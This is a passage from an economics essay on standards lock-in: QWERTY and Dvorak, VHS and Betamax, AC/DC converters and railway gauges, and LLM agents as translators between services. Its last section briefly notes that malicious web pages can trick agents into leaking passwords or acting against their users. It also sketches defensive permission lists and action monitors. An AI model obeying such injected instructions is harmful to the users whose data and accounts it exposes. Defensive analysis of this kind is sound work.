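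Kay's reading of the evidence has changed. In 2011, Kay argued that QWERTY was a near-optimal solution to a temporary problem and that this supported David, because a layout that outlives its purpose is a product of history. By 2025, Galbraith and Kay cited much the same counts as a reason to stop using QWERTY as an example of path dependence. The counts show only that the layout suited its first machine, not why people kept it afterwards.

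### Is QWERTY worse now?

Dvorak's layout puts the vowels under the left hand and the consonants that most often go with them under the right. According to a defence of the design on Shipman's website, one hand can then get into position while the other strikes a key. The idea is plausible, but the early tests of it are hard to trust.

The Navy's 1944 report found that typists who retrained on Dvorak improved eleven times as fast as typists on the standard keyboard. Galbraith and Kay point out that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak conducted the study and wrote the report, and that he stood to earn licence fees if people adopted his layout. He also supervised several other studies from that decade that favoured it. Many early comparisons used very few typists, sometimes only one. The Navy nonetheless ordered several thousand Dvorak machines, but the Treasury Department blocked the purchase.

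In the 1950s the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's office equipment, commissioned a test to help decide whether the government should switch to Dvorak. Earl Strong studied 20 typists and reported in 1956 that those on Dvorak were less accurate than those on the standard keyboard. He advised against the switch, and official interest ended. Galbraith and Kay describe the experiment as carefully controlled and unbiased. But a post on the Straight Dope message board, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which Strong already opposed buying new keyboards and retraining typists. If the letter is genuine, neither of the two most famous tests had a neutral investigator.

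Four later estimates all favour Dvorak, but by far less than Apple advertised. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% (as quoted by Kay), and saw no clear advantage in these figures. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. That sample was small, and typing letter pairs differs from typing continuous text.

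Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY may be better than Dvorak on modern keyboards because it alternates hands more often in the most common letter sequences. They compare only ten letter pairs and five triplets, so measurements of people typing deserve more weight. Dvorak most likely gives trained typists a small advantage, but the choice of layout probably matters less to everyone else. Galbraith and Kay cite research on 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group typed slowly and carefully, and self-taught typists were often nearly as fast as trained ones.

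### When a faster keyboard repays retraining

Suppose a QWERTY typist loses 100 hours of work learning Dvorak. If Dvorak is faster by a fraction g, each later hour of typing produces g hours' worth of extra output, so the typist breaks even after 100/g hours. The table applies this to someone who types 1,500 hours a year, roughly a full-time typist, and to someone who types 250 hours a year, about an hour every working day.

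| Speed advantage | Hours of typing to break even | At 1,500 hours a year | At 250 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.3%** | 4,348 | 2.9 years | 17 years |
| **5%** | 2,000 | 16 months | 8 years |
| **6.2%** | 1,613 | 13 months | 6.5 years |
| **20%** | 500 | 4 months | 2 years |
| **40%** | 250 | 2 months | 1 year |

The 100 hours are an assumption, and halving them would halve every figure. But the Navy's claim looks doubtful on almost any assumption. Ten days of full-time work come to 80 hours, in which a 5% advantage would yield 4 hours' worth of extra output and a 40% advantage 32. For the claim to hold, either retraining took very little time or Dvorak was far better than any later test suggests.

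The economist Deirdre McCloskey made the sceptics' case by asking why, if a better keyboard exists, an insurance company with 3,000 typists hasn't adopted it. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) reprints her challenge. David called it circular. In his view, it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct the failure.

McCloskey's test is better because an insurance company can buy its own machines and does not have to wait for anyone else to switch. If Dvorak made typists 40% faster, the company would recover its costs in two months, and its failure to switch would be hard to explain. This is good evidence against the most extravagant claims for Dvorak but poor evidence against a 5% advantage, because the company would have to keep each typist for 16 months to break even, and new recruits would keep arriving with QWERTY training. Having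 3,000 typists would not shorten that time, since the costs and the gains both grow in proportion to the number of typists.

Even a 2.3% advantage would be worthwhile for beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. Kay argues that an advantage of 2% to 6% would normally help a product beat its rivals, so something must have held Dvorak back. One obstacle in the age of typewriters was that beginners who learned Dvorak would have found few offices with Dvorak machines. Another was that employers gave little reward for extra speed. According to Galbraith and Kay, secretarial schools often certified typists at 30 or 40 words a minute and cared more about errors.

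Anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in the settings. Galbraith and Kay take QWERTY's survival despite this as a sign that history does not keep it in place. That goes too far, since beginners still see QWERTY printed on the keys and have to use other people's computers. But the disadvantages of using another layout are now small, as are the benefits.

### Three degrees of path dependence

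By the mid-1990s the argument had moved from keyboards to the definition of path dependence. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past influences the future, which they consider obvious, but object to the stronger claim that people become stuck with choices that no longer suit them. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates such claims into three degrees of path dependence.

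In the first degree of path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, just as someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people knew or could have found out that an alternative was better, and had a feasible way to adopt it, but did not.

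The same history can be second-degree or third-degree path dependence, depending on what people knew. In Arthur's case with identical adopters, everyone chooses technology A because it is worth more at first, although B would have served them better in the long run. This is second-degree if nobody could tell that B would improve faster, and may be third-degree if somebody could.

Only the third degree is a market failure, because only there was an achievable improvement not made. In the first degree there was nothing to improve, and in the second a government with the same information would have made the same choice. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a change. If a new keyboard would bring its users benefits worth 100 but getting everyone to move would cost 120, they should keep the old one, and their doing so is not a market failure.

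Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree path dependence to be rare. It requires someone to know which option is better and still fail to profit from it, for example by buying the rights cheaply and paying early users to adopt it. Dvorak and Dealey were in roughly this position, since they owned a patent on their layout and promoted it hard, but they failed. Perhaps the gain was too small to cover the cost of switching, though the two inventors may also have lacked the money to get people to switch.

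Liebowitz and Margolis read David's 1985 article as a third-degree claim because he wrote that "decentralized decision making" had kept the industry on the wrong system, which suggests that a central authority could have done better.

David (2000) replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that his critics had misunderstood path dependence. The concept concerns only how an outcome comes about, and the outcome need not be bad. Drivers in a new country might settle on the left or the right because of what the first few did, and either would serve them equally well. So a proof that QWERTY is as good as Dvorak would not show that people adopted it on merit.

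He also thinks that the third degree is rare by definition, because if everybody could gain from a move even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have moved. But those costs may themselves result from the early choice. If choosing the better keyboard at the outset would have cost nothing extra in the example above, users are right not to switch now but are still worse off by 100 than they might have been. Liebowitz and Margolis allow for this by including improvements that were feasible at some time in the past. The remaining dispute is over how much was ever feasible. As David says, the people who make an early choice cannot bargain with users who do not exist yet.

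David would judge a standard by the cost of patching its defects over the years, as well as by how well it works today. His example is the millennium bug, which existed because old software stored years as two digits. He put the cost of repairs at around $300 billion. Nobody has drawn up a full account for keyboards, which would have to include the time lost on every generation of typewriter.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David argues that where network effects are strong, theory gives no reason to expect the market to pick the best option, so anyone who says that it did should produce the evidence. He is right about the theory, but it does not show that QWERTY is a bad layout. His 1985 article called QWERTY the wrong system and repeated the Navy's figure, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument. By 1999 he considered the dispute a distraction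 and asked why economists did not study more important cases, such as the light-water nuclear reactor.

### Consequences for premise 4

QWERTY supports premise 4 less strongly than its fame suggests. The alternative has to be available when people choose, and Dvorak patented his layout some forty years after typists had settled on QWERTY. Compared with Dvorak, the choice of QWERTY was at worst second-degree path dependence. It could be third-degree only if the Ideal keyboard was better in the 1890s and people could have known it, which nobody has shown.

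Spanish typewriters are a much less famous but better example. Kay found that typing a nineteenth-century Spanish novel on QWERTY would have produced 1,330 risky pairs at the spot where the typebars for A, Z and S hang together. The French layout would have produced none at that spot and the Italian layout one. Both would have suited Spanish better in this respect, but the Spanish-speaking world adopted QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that manufacturers thought the Spanish market too small for its own layout, so it took the one that came with American exports. A standard that had won in one place thus spread to another where it fitted badly, even though existing alternatives would have fitted well. The harm was limited to jammed typebars, and it shrank as typewriters changed.

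The English keyboard illustrates a different risk, that people choose a standard for good reasons and keep it after those reasons no longer apply. A cooperation protocol could become outdated in the same way, as the copy-only program would once developers began to fix bugs separately.

The loss in that case would be much larger than a few per cent of typing speed, since agents with different copies would stop cooperating. The history of QWERTY does not show whether a standard that caused such a large loss would survive. A company with its own typewriters would soon have abandoned a keyboard that wasted a third of its typists' time, because it could switch without waiting for anyone else. But a developer whose agents need partners that run the same program cannot switch alone.

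## VHS, Betamax and the advantage of an installed base

Unlike an office choosing its typewriters, people who wanted to rent films on videocassette depended on which recorders other people had bought. From 1976, Sony's Betamax competed for these customers with VHS, an incompatible format from the Victor Company of Japan (JVC), then a minor firm in the industry. VHS won so completely that Sony began to make VHS recorders in 1988. Betamax had come first and, according to a popular account, was also the better format.

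### Sony's head start

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces VHS and Betamax to the U-Matic, a bulky cassette recorder that Sony, JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, agreed to support in 1970. Sony seems to have been ready to make a smaller machine even then, but its partners were not, and Sony's engineers came to see the compromise as a mistake.

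Sony had already begun preparing to manufacture Betamax when it offered the format to Matsushita, JVC and the American company RCA in late 1974. RCA had recently tried out 200 of its own recorders on American customers and concluded that a successful machine had to record for at least two hours, while Betamax recorded for one. All three companies declined Sony's offer.

Sony launched Betamax in Japan in April 1975 for 229,800 yen, about $800, and in the United States the following February. JVC's first VHS recorder went on sale in October 1976 for 256,000 yen, with a two-hour tape. By then Sony had sold more than 100,000 machines, according to the NYU Stern business school case study *Betamax and VHS* (2002). Sony released its own two-hour model five months later.

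Cusumano and colleagues give production figures for both formats:

| Year | Betamax machines made | VHS machines made | Betamax share that year | Betamax share of all made so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1976** | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% | 64% |
| **1977** | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% | 58% |
| **1978** | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% | 48% |
| **1980** | 1.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% | 39% |
| **1984** | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% | 26% |
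| **1985** | 3.4 million | 41.0 million | 8% | 20% |
| **1988** | 0.1 million | 44.8 million | 0.3% | 11% |

At the end of 1977, Betamax led VHS by a total of 170,000 machines. In 1978 the VHS manufacturers could make 126,000 a month and the Betamax manufacturers 65,000, so at full capacity the VHS side could close that gap in less than three months. Nearly all eventual buyers had yet to choose a format. Manufacturers had made about 1.1 million machines in the two formats by the end of 1977, and would make some 240 million by the end of 1988.

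### How VHS took the lead

Sony wanted partners that could build Betamax recorders themselves, and it refused to make machines for other firms to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony turned it down, saying Betamax was not yet perfected. Cusumano and colleagues think Sony was still hoping to win over Matsushita. Hitachi chose VHS that December, and JVC agreed to supply it with finished recorders, although JVC could make only two or three thousand a month, while Sony could make more than seven thousand. JVC also let its partners help develop the format. In the summer of 1976 Japan's trade ministry, which favoured Betamax because it was already on the market, tried and failed to get the two sides to agree on one standard.

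Matsushita publicly adopted VHS in January 1977. The next month RCA, which wanted a recorder to sell in America, asked Matsushita for one that could run for at least three hours, long enough to record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and had a four-hour machine within two months. RCA ordered about 50,000 for that year and advertised them at $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax recorders made by Sony, cut its price to $996, but it paid Sony $100 more for each machine than RCA paid Matsushita.

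General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes also joined the VHS group in 1977 because they thought whichever format RCA supported would probably dominate the American market. They helped make that expectation true by acting on it, much as buyers do in Katz and Shapiro's model.

Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's victory mainly to its longer tape, while Cusumano and colleagues attribute it mainly to JVC's alliances and Matsushita's factories. The timing partly supports the tape explanation, because VHS overtook Betamax during the year and a half in which Sony had no recorder to match the four-hour VHS machine. But VHS's share of production still rose after Sony introduced a 4.5-hour recorder in March 1979, from 61% that year to 80% in 1984. The two explanations also overlap, since Matsushita developed the four-hour machine to win RCA as a partner.

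### Film rental and the size of the network effect

Films on cassette contributed little to this early lead. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American video recorder owners bought no prerecorded tapes. They mostly recorded television programmes to watch later, and blank cassettes were easy to find in either format, so it hardly mattered to them which format other people owned.

Sales and rentals of prerecorded cassettes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986, and the indirect network effect became strong. Shops stocked films in the format that most of their customers used. This gave new buyers a reason to choose that format, and their choices gave shops a reason to stock more of it. RCA had helped to start this process in 1978 by giving every buyer two free cassettes from Magnetic Video, the first company to offer feature films on tape. Magnetic Video soon had the capacity to copy 2.4 VHS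 tapes for every Betamax tape. In Britain, television rental companies had ties to JVC and Hitachi and favoured VHS when they began to rent out films.

Zenith switched to VHS in 1984, and Betamax production fell by 44% the next year. Cusumano and colleagues think that without film rental, VHS would probably still have won in the long run, but Betamax might have survived as a second format, perhaps for high-quality home recording.

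Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, estimated the network effect by modelling buyers' choices and producers' prices in the American market from 1981 to 1988. The network advantage of VHS explains at least 70.3% to 86.8%, depending on the year, of the logarithm of the ratio between VHS and Betamax sales. If VHS outsold Betamax by four to one in a year when the figure was 70.3%, the ratio without the network advantage would have been at most 4 to the power of 0.297, or about 1.5 to one. At 86.8%, it would have been at most about 1.2 to one. VHS would still have led in this example, but by a small enough margin that both formats could have survived. In the early 1980s, most of the advantage came from the expectation that VHS would grow faster, which may be why VHS could gain so much from a modest lead in machines already sold.

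Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, also found a significant network effect, and estimated that Betamax would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively at an early stage. This suggests that VHS was not bound to win. But low prices would not have been enough for Sony, because demand exceeded supply in the early years, and in 1978 Sony could make 45,000 machines a month to Matsushita's 100,000. It would also have needed much larger factories, or the partners it had turned away.

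A second paper, Park's *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004), used simulations and found no point at which VHS's lead became irreversible. Sony's actual countermeasures interrupted the trend only briefly, but a large enough advantage for Betamax could have reversed it. The size needed depended on the gap between the installed bases and on buyers' expectations. As in Arthur's example, a rescue would have cost more the longer Sony waited.

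### Did the better format lose?

People who say that Betamax was better usually mean its picture. According to NYU Stern's case study, VHS had the poorer picture at first, and Cusumano and colleagues think that Betamax may have been slightly better. Liebowitz and Margolis quote a 1989 review by Bruce Klopfenstein, who found that technical experts saw no such advantage. Of four comparisons in *Consumer Reports*, two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one found no difference. Any advantage Betamax had in picture quality was small enough for careful testers to miss.

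The real difference between VHS and Betamax was the size of the cassette. Sony had made its cassette the size of a paperback because it thought customers would want to carry tapes around, and Betamax was better for anyone who wanted compact cassettes. The larger VHS cassette held more tape. Running a tape more slowly fits more onto it but worsens the picture, so a VHS machine could record for longer at the same tape speed, or run the tape faster for the same recording time. Sony was also first with many new features, but its rivals usually caught up within months, and Matsushita matched its high-fidelity sound within one month.

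Buyers seem to have cared more about recording time. JVC's staff opposed the four-hour mode as a "bastardization" of VHS because it reduced picture quality, and JVC did not sell a four-hour machine under its own name until 1979. RCA's customers bought four-hour machines anyway. A Zenith marketing executive later admitted that the longer playing time had turned out to be very important.

Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, points out that videocassettes are harder to judge than keyboards. Buyers care about picture quality, playing time, cassette size and durability, and only their purchases can show how much each matters to them. But network effects make purchases a poor guide to preferences. Somebody who chose VHS in 1985 may have liked Betamax better but wanted the films available on VHS. Sales in 1977 and 1978 are more informative because few people rented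 films then, and VHS gained ground quickly in those years. These sales partly reflect RCA's reputation and Matsushita's ability to deliver machines, but they give no sign that most buyers wanted Betamax and settled for VHS.

A third format, the V-2000 from the Dutch company Philips, may be a better example of a good design that came too late. Cusumano and colleagues praise many of its technical features. But it reached the market only in 1980, after most other European brands had committed to VHS, and in 1983 it had 3% of sales across six large national markets. It was also complicated and expensive to make.

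### What a sponsor can do

In *The Art of Standards Wars*, Shapiro and Varian (1999) argue that a company's success can depend on its ability to fight a standards war. They identify seven key assets and two basic tactics, building an early lead and managing expectations. In their book *Information Rules*, such assets include control of an installed base, intellectual property, the ability to innovate and an early start. Sony had most of these in 1975, though its patents gave it little protection because it had agreed to share video patents with Matsushita and JVC. Sony lost because a rival was better at persuading other firms that the rival's format would win.

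Announcing a product early can slow the adoption of a rival. In July 1976 Sony demonstrated its latest Betamax to several manufacturers, but some of them decided to wait for VHS, which was not yet on sale. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, found evidence that the early announcement of DIVX, an incompatible rival to the DVD, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players. Volunteers can do the same for a standard that nobody owns by publishing a draft and a timetable, but people will believe a company with a factory more readily than a committee whose members are free to leave.

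Low prices are harder to arrange for a standard that nobody owns, because some firm has to bear the early losses and expect to recover them. Yet RCA undercut Sony without owning any part of VHS, because it expected to sell a great many recorders. Other unowned standards can benefit from price cuts in the same way if firms make money from products that use them, though no firm will want to pay the whole cost of promoting a standard that also helps its competitors. Timing also matters. In a study of the American video-game market, Clements and Ohashi found that low introductory prices work best early in a console's life, and a wide choice of games later.

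Alliances and open licensing helped VHS the most. By 1984 about 40 companies supported it, compared with a dozen for Betamax. Sharing the technology so freely later kept JVC from earning much on its investment. A standard that nobody owns can offer even better terms, and its users need not fear that an owner will raise the fees once they depend on it. But it has no factory behind it to supply partners with finished machines, as JVC supplied Hitachi.

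Finally, a sponsor can make a new product compatible with the old one, so that existing customers lose nothing by upgrading. Sony partly failed to do this. Cusumano and colleagues record that Sony's two-hour Betamax was not compatible with the one-hour version, although their list of Sony's products includes a model with both settings. Any designer can use this tactic if nobody owns the old standard, but a company that owns it can prevent others from doing so by refusing to license the standard.

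### Consequences for premises 2 and 4

Premise 2 is that timing and chance partly determine which protocol leads early. Betamax had the market almost to itself for a year and a half but fell behind within two years of VHS's launch, so the first product does not always win. Betamax's lead may have been unusually fragile, though, because early owners could make full use of a recorder whatever other people had bought. A cooperation protocol, by contrast, is useless to an agent until it meets another agent it can cooperate with.

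The role of chance is harder to assess. In a 1990 article, Arthur attributed the victory of VHS partly to luck, but he wrongly assumed that the two formats had started at about the same time. Liebowitz and Margolis object that VHS won separately in several national markets, which would be unlikely if luck had decided each one. In 1983, VHS had between 60% and 75% of sales in each of the six markets for which Cusumano and colleagues give figures. But these markets were hardly independent, because the same Japanese manufacturers supplied all of them and JVC had recruited most of the European brands.

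Cusumano and colleagues conclude that the companies' deliberate decisions mattered more than chance. This does not show that the better format wins. Sony's refusal to build recorders for Hitachi had nothing to do with how well Betamax worked, and if Ohashi's estimate is right, a bolder Sony could have won with the same format. Premise 2 should therefore be amended slightly to say that the early lead may also depend on how well a protocol's sponsor treats its partners.

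The case gives little support to premise 4, that the early leader may be worse than an available alternative. VHS and Betamax were so similar that either would have served most buyers well, and by the early 1980s Betamax could record for five hours. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is at most first-degree path dependence. Manufacturers made about 26 million Betamax recorders, and people who owned them lost out because film distributors had less and less reason to serve them. That loss came from owning the losing format, and VHS owners would have suffered it if Betamax had won.

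## Converters between rival standards, from electric current to AI translation

Betamax owners missed out on new films because their recorders could not play VHS cassettes. A century earlier, many of the first electricity customers had also bought equipment for a standard that lost, but they could keep using it for decades because power companies installed machines that converted the winning kind of current into the losing kind. Such converters bear on premise 3 of the lock-in argument, that any single party loses more than it gains by replacing a leading standard. Someone with a converter can adopt a new standard without giving up the network of the old one.

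### Direct and alternating current

Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. It supplied 110-volt direct current, which always flows in one direction. By 1884 it had 508 customers with more than 10,000 lamps, according to the state's grid operator, NYISO.

The low voltage of Edison's direct-current system made it safer but limited its reach. Millard (1992), in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems and the Persistence of Direct Current*, puts the economic limit at about a mile. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and a wire wastes power in proportion to the square of the current. Sending 11 kilowatts takes 100 amps at 110 volts but 10 amps at 1,100 volts, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much power at the higher voltage. A company could instead accept the original loss and use a hundredth of the copper. This saving became more valuable as the price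 of copper doubled between 1886 and 1888. Edison's improved three-wire system extended direct current's economic limit to about six miles.

Customers still needed low voltages, so a company sending power a long way had to raise the voltage at the station and lower it again near the customer. A transformer does this with alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The changing current in one coil of wire induces a current in a second coil beside it, and the number of turns in each coil determines the voltage. A steady direct current induces nothing, so a transformer cannot change its voltage. George Westinghouse's company installed its first alternating-current system in Buffalo in 1886.

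Edison's direct-current system had a head start, with an estimated 121 central stations by October 1887. Its motors came to matter more than its lamps. Tramways were the most profitable part of the electrical industry in the 1890s, and trams, lifts and fans all used direct-current motors. An alternating-current motor appeared in that decade, but it was hard to start and poor at changing speed. A power company that abandoned direct current would therefore have lost some of its best business.

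Edison called alternating current "not worth the attention of practical men" and tried to prove it was dangerous. His engineers used it to electrocute dogs, calves and horses. But General Electric, formed from his businesses in 1892, quickly began making alternating-current equipment.

The rotary converter let power companies use both systems. Alternating current turned its rotor, as in a motor, and a rotating switch reversed the connections in step with the current so that the output always flowed the same way. A company could generate alternating current in one large plant, send it across the city at high voltage and convert it near the customers. Millard describes how small direct-current stations became substations that did this conversion, while customers kept their existing motors. Even the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, whose choice of alternating current in the 1890s seemed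 to settle the argument, sold most of its power to customers who converted it, the largest of them to 600-volt direct current.

David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, call converters gateway technologies because they connect incompatible subsystems. They stress the rotary converter's influence on how alternating current spread and displaced direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. The converter allowed the contest to end without forcing early users to scrap their equipment. A company could add alternating-current generators as demand grew and replace its older equipment when it wore out.

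According to The Herald's *New York finally pulls plug on DC electricity*, the utility Con Edison stopped developing its direct-current network in 1928 but continued to supply its major customers. It cut off the last of them on 14 November 2007, 125 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. Some lifts in the city still ran on direct current, so their owners had to convert the alternating-current supply themselves.

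Because both currents stayed in use for so long, some New York apartments had outlets for each that looked the same. Edison Tech Center's *New York City Historic Power Plants* recounts that many people burned out appliances by using the wrong one. The converter was one reason for the delay, but Millard also points to local politics, especially in London, where municipalities protected their own small stations from a large alternating-current plant that would have replaced them.

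### Breaks of gauge on the railways

Railways had no converter as good as this one. Early North American engineers chose different gauges, or distances between the rails, because few expected local lines to form a single network. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000) identifies nine regions in the 1860s, each with its own prevailing gauge. From 1855 to 1865, a train could reach on average only 17% or 18% of the continent's network without a break of gauge.

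Where two gauges differed by several inches, some companies laid a third rail so that trains of both kinds could use the line. Where the difference was an inch or so, they used broad wheels that could run on either. Others lifted each car off its wheels and lowered it onto a different set. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* puts the rate at eight to ten cars an hour, so a train of 40 cars would have taken four or five hours.

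Gross (2016), in *The Ties that Bind*, calls these methods "a distant second-best to an integrated network". Cars on exchanged wheels ran slowly and tended to tip on curves. Adjustable wheels often worked loose and derailed the train. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried adjustable wheels in 1869, found they did not work well, and began converting its track three years later.

A third rail was expensive, but it allowed gradual change. It was a form of dual support, or running an old and a new standard side by side, as internet operators later did with IPv4 and IPv6. Another Canadian line, the Great Western, added a third rail in 1865 and 1866, and two American railways that wanted the through traffic paid much of the cost. The Pennsylvania Railroad found a cheaper way to join lines whose gauges differed by an inch and a half. It altered its own track on both sides of the break, splitting the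 difference into three half-inch steps that trains could cross.

By the early 1880s the South was the only large region with a different gauge. Most of its track was five feet wide, while the standard elsewhere was 4 feet 8½ inches. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, Southern railways converted 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard for the same trains to run on both. Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2* explains that workers had removed some of the old spikes beforehand and driven in others at the new position, so during the changeover they mostly had to pull out the remaining spikes and push one rail inwards. Puffert puts the cost at about $150 a mile, including the work on engines and cars.

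The railways could act together because most of them belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates. Gross used the cartel's records to compare rail traffic from the North with steamship traffic on the same 52 routes, since breaks of gauge didn't affect ships. On short routes, rail traffic rose by 175% to 250% relative to shipping. The effect shrank with distance and disappeared at about 700 to 750 miles, presumably because a fixed delay matters less on a long journey. Railways had used hoists and other adapters for years, so the size of the shift shows how far those adapters had fallen short of full compatibility.

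But total shipments did not grow. The cartel did not lower its prices, so the railways kept the savings. Gross estimates that trade on these routes would have risen by about 20% if the carriers had competed, but adds that competing railways might never have organised the change.

### What a converter does to incentives

A converter lets users of one standard deal with users of another, which makes it easier both to adopt a new standard and to keep an old one. Suppose being able to deal with everybody is worth 10 points to a user, and being able to deal with half of them is worth 5. The new standard is in itself worth 2 points more than the old one, but anyone who owns old equipment loses 3.5 points by replacing it. A converter preserves 90% of the value of dealing with people on the other standard.

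| User's choice | Without a converter | With a converter |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer takes the old standard while everyone uses it** | 10 | 10 |
| **Newcomer takes the new standard while everyone uses the old** | 2 | 11 |
| **Owner keeps the old standard after 90% have moved** | 1 | 9.1 |
| **Owner switches after 90% have moved** | 7.5 | 8.4 |

The new standard gets started only if the converter is available. Newcomers then choose the new standard straight away, and premise 3 does not hold for them. But the converter also lets the last owners of old equipment keep using it, as New York's direct-current customers did.

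That may be harmless. With 100 users, moving the last ten would cost 35 points and bring benefits of 38, including 9 for the ninety who had already moved. So the group loses only 3 points if the ten stay where they are. If replacing each user's equipment cost 4 points instead of 3.5, the group would be better off not moving them.

A mediocre converter can do more damage. Suppose it preserves only half the value of dealing with users of the other standard. A newcomer would get 2 + 5 = 7 points from the new standard and would stay with the old one. Now suppose that users have already split into two equal groups with equally good standards. Without a converter, each group has a strong reason to adopt the other's standard, because switching together would gain its members 5 points each at a cost of 3.5. With the mediocre converter, they would gain only 2.5 each, so neither group switches. If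 one group did switch, all 100 users together would gain 250 points at a total cost of 175, but the group that switched would bear the whole cost and get only half the benefit. The other group could offer to pay part of the cost, as the two American railways did in Canada.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a firm with a large network may refuse compatibility to protect it. On the internet, such a firm can usually withhold the technical access that converters need, but AI agents may be able to convert between standards without that access.

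### Agents as converters

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents built on large language models will make it cheap to connect almost any two digital services, and that companies will be unable in practice to prevent this. They call this universal interoperability. Many services remain separate today because programmers would have to write the connecting code and repair it whenever either service changed, and others because a company with many users profits from making it hard for them to leave.

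Agents reduce the work of connecting services that use different formats by translating between them. An agent that reads the technical descriptions of two services can work out that "surname" in one means "family name" in the other, and write a program that converts the records. The program can then run repeatedly without the language model.

Agents can also get round a company's refusal to cooperate. A company may offer no connection for other people's software, but it still has to show its customers a website, and an agent can read the page, fill in the forms and click the buttons as a customer would. On WebArena, a benchmark that tests this ability on realistic websites, scores rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. Marro and Torr also list six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that had recently released agents that can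 use the web.

The scores are strong evidence that agents can operate ordinary websites, but weaker evidence that a company cannot keep agents out, because the benchmark's sites do not block them. Message protocols for agents should be easier to work with than a hostile website, because MCP and A2A have public specifications and their designers want other developers to use them. Marro and Torr recommend that agent software include adapters between such protocols so that developers can switch if they need to.

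### Agora

Agents might not need to wait for anyone to write a specification. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system called Agora, in which agents devise their own formats. Agents use fixed formats for common requests because this is cheaper than having a language model process every message. They use plain English for rare requests because a fixed format covers only the cases its designers thought of.

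In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two ran on different language models and began in English. After several exchanges they negotiated a protocol document, a plain-text description of a message format. Each request would contain a place and a date, and each reply the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each agent then wrote a short program to handle its side of the exchange.

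Later requests carry a hash of the document, a short code computed from its text. An agent that receives a hash checks whether it has a program for that document. If it does, it runs the program without using its language model. If not, it can download the document and have the model answer, and it may write a program once such requests become frequent. The agents go back to English if a program fails.

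Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, compared with 2 cents for an average exchange in English, so the effort paid for itself by the third request.

A larger demonstration had 85 assistants send 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and food delivery. Using Agora cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 for using only English, though these figures don't show whether the answers were right. The agents could share protocol documents through common databases, and they gradually settled on the same documents for the same tasks. All of them belonged to one research team, so none had a reason to refuse a format or mislead another agent.

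Agora's agents still need a standard way to send a message, its hash and the address of the document. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, calls this a "minimal message contract". Network effects also remain, because a format is cheaper to use when the other agent already has a program for it. But if replacing a format costs a few cents, an early choice is unlikely to lock anyone in for long.

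### Errors, attacks and blocked access

A bad translation can be harder to notice than a railway car on the wrong wheels, which stops or leaves the track. A temperature in Fahrenheit, for example, may pass for one in Celsius. Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents may match the wrong fields or leave some out, silently corrupting data. If 1% of translations contain an unnoticed mistake, a task that depends on 20 of them has an 18% chance of including at least one. Agora's hashes do not solve this problem, because they confirm only that two agents have the same document, not that both have understood it correctly.

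Marro and Torr propose that developers share tested code for common connections and that services publish changes in machine-readable form. They also propose using formally defined vocabularies where these exist and leaving language models to fill the gaps. This should reduce errors, but it brings back some of the slow work of standardisation that agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

Agents that connect many services are also attractive targets for attackers. A malicious web page can trick an agent into giving away passwords or doing something its user never asked for. Marro and Torr would give each agent a signed document that lists what it may do. A separate program would check every action against the list, and another would stop the agent or undo its work if something went wrong. They consider the checking program the hardest part because it must be fast and not keep interrupting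 the user with false alarms.

Companies can also resist. Many forbid automated access in their terms of service, and the internet company Cloudflare leads suspected AI crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages to waste the crawlers' resources. Boulos (2025) complains that platforms block agents arbitrarily and looks to the law for a remedy. Other critics want governments to require companies to open their systems, rather than relying on agents to bypass the barriers. Marro and Torr reply that legislation is slow and that dominant firms may be entrenched by the time it takes effect. They think agents can help users now and laws should complement them.

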